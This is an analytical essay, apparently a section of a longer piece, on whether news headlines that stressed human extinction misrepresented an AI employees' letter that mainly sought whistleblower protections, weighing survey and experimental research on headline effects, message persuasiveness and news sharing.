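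Defenders of the headlines can also point to what the people behind the letter believed. Geoffrey Hinton, who endorsed it, was worried, as were Kokotajlo and Nanda. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as putting the "existential threat" at more than 50% in April 2024, two months before the letter. Bensinger and his colleagues had a reason to choose an alarming quotation, because they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hinton has more recently given a figure of 10–20% and called all such estimates "a wild guess".

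His numbers aren't reliable, but his fear was real, and he wasn't alone. Newton, who had read the letter, also expected people to judge it by their views on existential risk. So a reader could connect the letter with extinction without seeing an extinction headline. Still, these were the beliefs of individuals. Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, so nobody can look up what they thought about extinction. A story about a joint letter should lead on something the whole group put forward, though extinction could be a fair lead for a story about Hinton's or Kokotajlo's own fears.

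The group included the extinction clause but offered no new evidence for it. The letter's nine references are all to earlier statements by other people. The signatories offered no new evidence about inequality or misinformation either, so the lack of evidence is a reason to lead on what they wanted rather than on any of the risks.

The main problem with the extinction headlines is that they missed what was new in the letter, which was that employees were asking for the freedom to tell the public what they knew. All four demands concern this freedom, as does the letter's title. It was already known that people at these companies thought AI might cause extinction, because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement about it a year earlier.

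But a headline about whistleblower protections alone leaves out why anyone would need them, so a reader could easily take the story for an ordinary employment dispute. Fox Business told its readers what the signatories feared most but not what they had asked for. Tom's Guide included both the danger and the signatories' demands in one headline, which was fair to the letter.

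## What extinction headlines do to readers

An extinction headline could make readers care less about present harms, and it could also leave them unaware that the signatories had asked for whistleblower protection. Researchers have tested the first effect with headlines about AI in general. None of the studies described here tested the second, and none used coverage of the letter, so they can't show what readers of that coverage came to believe. But their results suggest that the second effect is the bigger worry.

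### Whether readers care less about present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first ran on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, and the second on 21 May with 1,500 people each in the United States and the UK. The third, with 4,800 Americans, ran on 13 June, nine days after the letter appeared.

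In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

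The participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many makes a few false positives likely, so the table gives the p-values they adjusted for this. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

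| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
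| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people a little more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Six of the seven estimates were increases, including the only significant one.

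The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance. Participants who had read about existential threats thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the critics would predict. The drop didn't reappear in a larger experiment in June, where every participant rated all the outcomes. But that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect among British readers.

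These results make it unlikely that one extinction headline about the letter made readers noticeably less worried about bias or misinformation, since five such headlines in a row did not reliably do so. But the control group had read nothing, while an editor covering the letter was choosing between headlines, and one that named inequality might have made readers more concerned about it. The published results don't include a direct comparison between people who read about existential threats and people who read about present harms.

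The experiments also can't settle whether extinction warnings distract governments and funders. Hoes and Gilardi trace part of the dispute to an older fear that misguided worries about AI would misdirect resources. Survey participants rated each problem separately, but a minister with a limited budget has to choose between problems.

The participants rated present harms well above existential ones for likelihood and for AI's capability to cause them. The difference in likelihood is unsurprising, since some present harms are already happening. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That goes a bit further than the ratings, because participants rated the potential impact of the two kinds about equally.

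### Whether extinction moves people to act

Believing that AI could be catastrophic is different from wanting to do something about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

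Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Inequality, the first item on the letter's risk list, also did poorly overall, though it was the strongest theme among people aged 25 to 34. The themes that did best, jobs and children, are not on the letter's list. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include misinformation as a theme. So their results give little reason to think that a headline about one of the letter's other risks would have stirred the public much more.

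This method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if they all work. The ranking doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to move people, or that they put people off. It also relies on what people said would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

The four authors work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want a public movement for AI regulation and argue that campaigners should begin with everyday harms, so the result suits their strategy. They acknowledge several weaknesses, including that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations, such as people's reluctance to think about death, apply to AI. They hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to broader rules, such as whistleblower protections, which the letter's signatories wanted.

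Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. These searches were rare throughout. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and rose again in August 2025 during news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The paper describes no rise in June 2024. This is weak evidence, because search figures are volatile and many people read a headline without searching, but it gives no sign that the letter's coverage caused a surge in public interest in extinction.

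### Whether the full story corrects the headline

Most stories with extinction headlines included the full list of risks, so people who read to the end could have learned that the letter was about more than extinction. But psychologists have found that reading the article only partly undoes the effect of its headline.

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that are the closest match to the letter's case. They studied headlines that are true but stress a secondary point instead of the main one. An extinction headline about the letter is much the same, because the letter gives far more space to its demands than to extinction.

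Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment. Fifty-one students at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. In each story, the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Some students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and others saw an accurate but misleading one, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, students averaged 58% with the matching headlines and 46% with the misleading ones.

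The headlines also affected what readers concluded and what they intended to do. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers readers towards one interpretation, and that readers then struggle to update their memory when the story supports a different one. If so, someone who began the Fox Business story expecting a warning about extinction would tend to read the rest of the risk list as background to that warning.

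For opinion pieces, the headline had no effect on memory but did influence readers' opinions. According to Big Think, the researchers gave readers the same article about genetically modified food, which quoted both a group of scientific academies and an invented campaigner. Some saw it under a headline saying such food was safe, and others under one saying it might carry long-term health risks.

Fifty-one students is a small sample, but Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane (2022) found something similar in two much larger experiments, reported in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. Participants saw an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or one phrased as a question, either alone or with the article. They then answered three questions about what the article reported and three that required them to apply it to a new case.

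In the first experiment, 629 American adults saw either a headline about white wine and skin cancer or the headline with its article. When the headline was accurate, those who read the article answered an average of 0.73 more of the three factual questions correctly than those who saw only the headline. When the headline was exaggerated ("White wine has a scary link to skin cancer"), reading the article made no difference to the score.

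The second experiment, with 1,674 people and three other news stories, was more encouraging. Reading the article raised scores on the applied questions by 0.51 on average. But people who read the whole article under an exaggerated headline still scored 0.17 lower on those questions, and 0.19 lower on the factual questions, than people who read it under an accurate one. The headline didn't change how much at risk people felt personally in either experiment.

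These headlines exaggerated the facts, whereas most of the extinction headlines misled readers mainly by omission. Omission could have a weaker or stronger effect than exaggeration.

A gloomier tone alone may matter less. *Framing the News* (Smoak, Barideaux and Christ, 2026) paired positive and negative headlines about censorship with articles of matching or opposite tone. Among 143 students, a mismatch slightly improved comprehension when the headline was positive and made no difference when it was negative. Among another 191 students recruited online, a mismatch had no effect. But this was a weak test, because only about a quarter of the first group rated the headline's tone as the researchers had intended.

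Readers can correct the impression a headline gives them only if the story contains the missing information. The Fox Business story described none of the letter's demands, so even careful readers would not have learned about them from it.

### Readers who never open the story

Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link first. Sharing without clicking was more common for political content at either extreme than for neutral content, and more common when a link matched the sharer's own politics.

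The figure covers sharing, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of readers see only headlines. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the study covered only links that Facebook users in the United States had shared more than 100 times. Euronews (2024) adds that some people may have read a story elsewhere before sharing it, and that a small number of very active partisan accounts could explain part of the pattern. Dolan (2024) points out in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content* that the researchers had only aggregated data, so they couldn't follow individual users.

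Even so, an extinction headline very probably reached many people who never read the story beneath it. Anyone who saw only the Fox Business or Digital Trends headline could not tell from it that the letter was about employees' freedom to speak.

Slightly misleading headlines can have serious effects when enough people see them. Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* describes research by Jennifer Allen, who found that slightly misleading or provocative headlines from mainstream outlets slowed COVID-19 vaccination in the United States more than fake news did. But those headlines concerned a decision that millions of people were about to make, and few readers of the letter's coverage faced a comparable one.

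### Why an editor might choose extinction

Editors have a commercial reason to prefer the most serious item on a list. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used experiments in which Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, showed different readers different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The main analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines that readers saw more than 205 million times.

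Each additional negative word in a headline of average length, about 15 words, raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Each experiment compared different headlines for the same story, so the difference came from the wording, not the news. Readers clicked on an average of 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. That effect is small for any one headline, but a large news site could still find it worthwhile.

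Applying this directly to "extinction" is a stretch, because the most common negative words in Upworthy's headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder and fit many more stories. Smoak and colleagues found that negative headlines did not make people more interested in an article or more willing to share it, though their samples were far smaller than Upworthy's.

Editors could write a negative headline about the letter without mentioning extinction, using words such as "reckless" or "dangers". Some of those who chose extinction may have done so partly to get clicks, but most of their competitors had the same incentive and chose something else.
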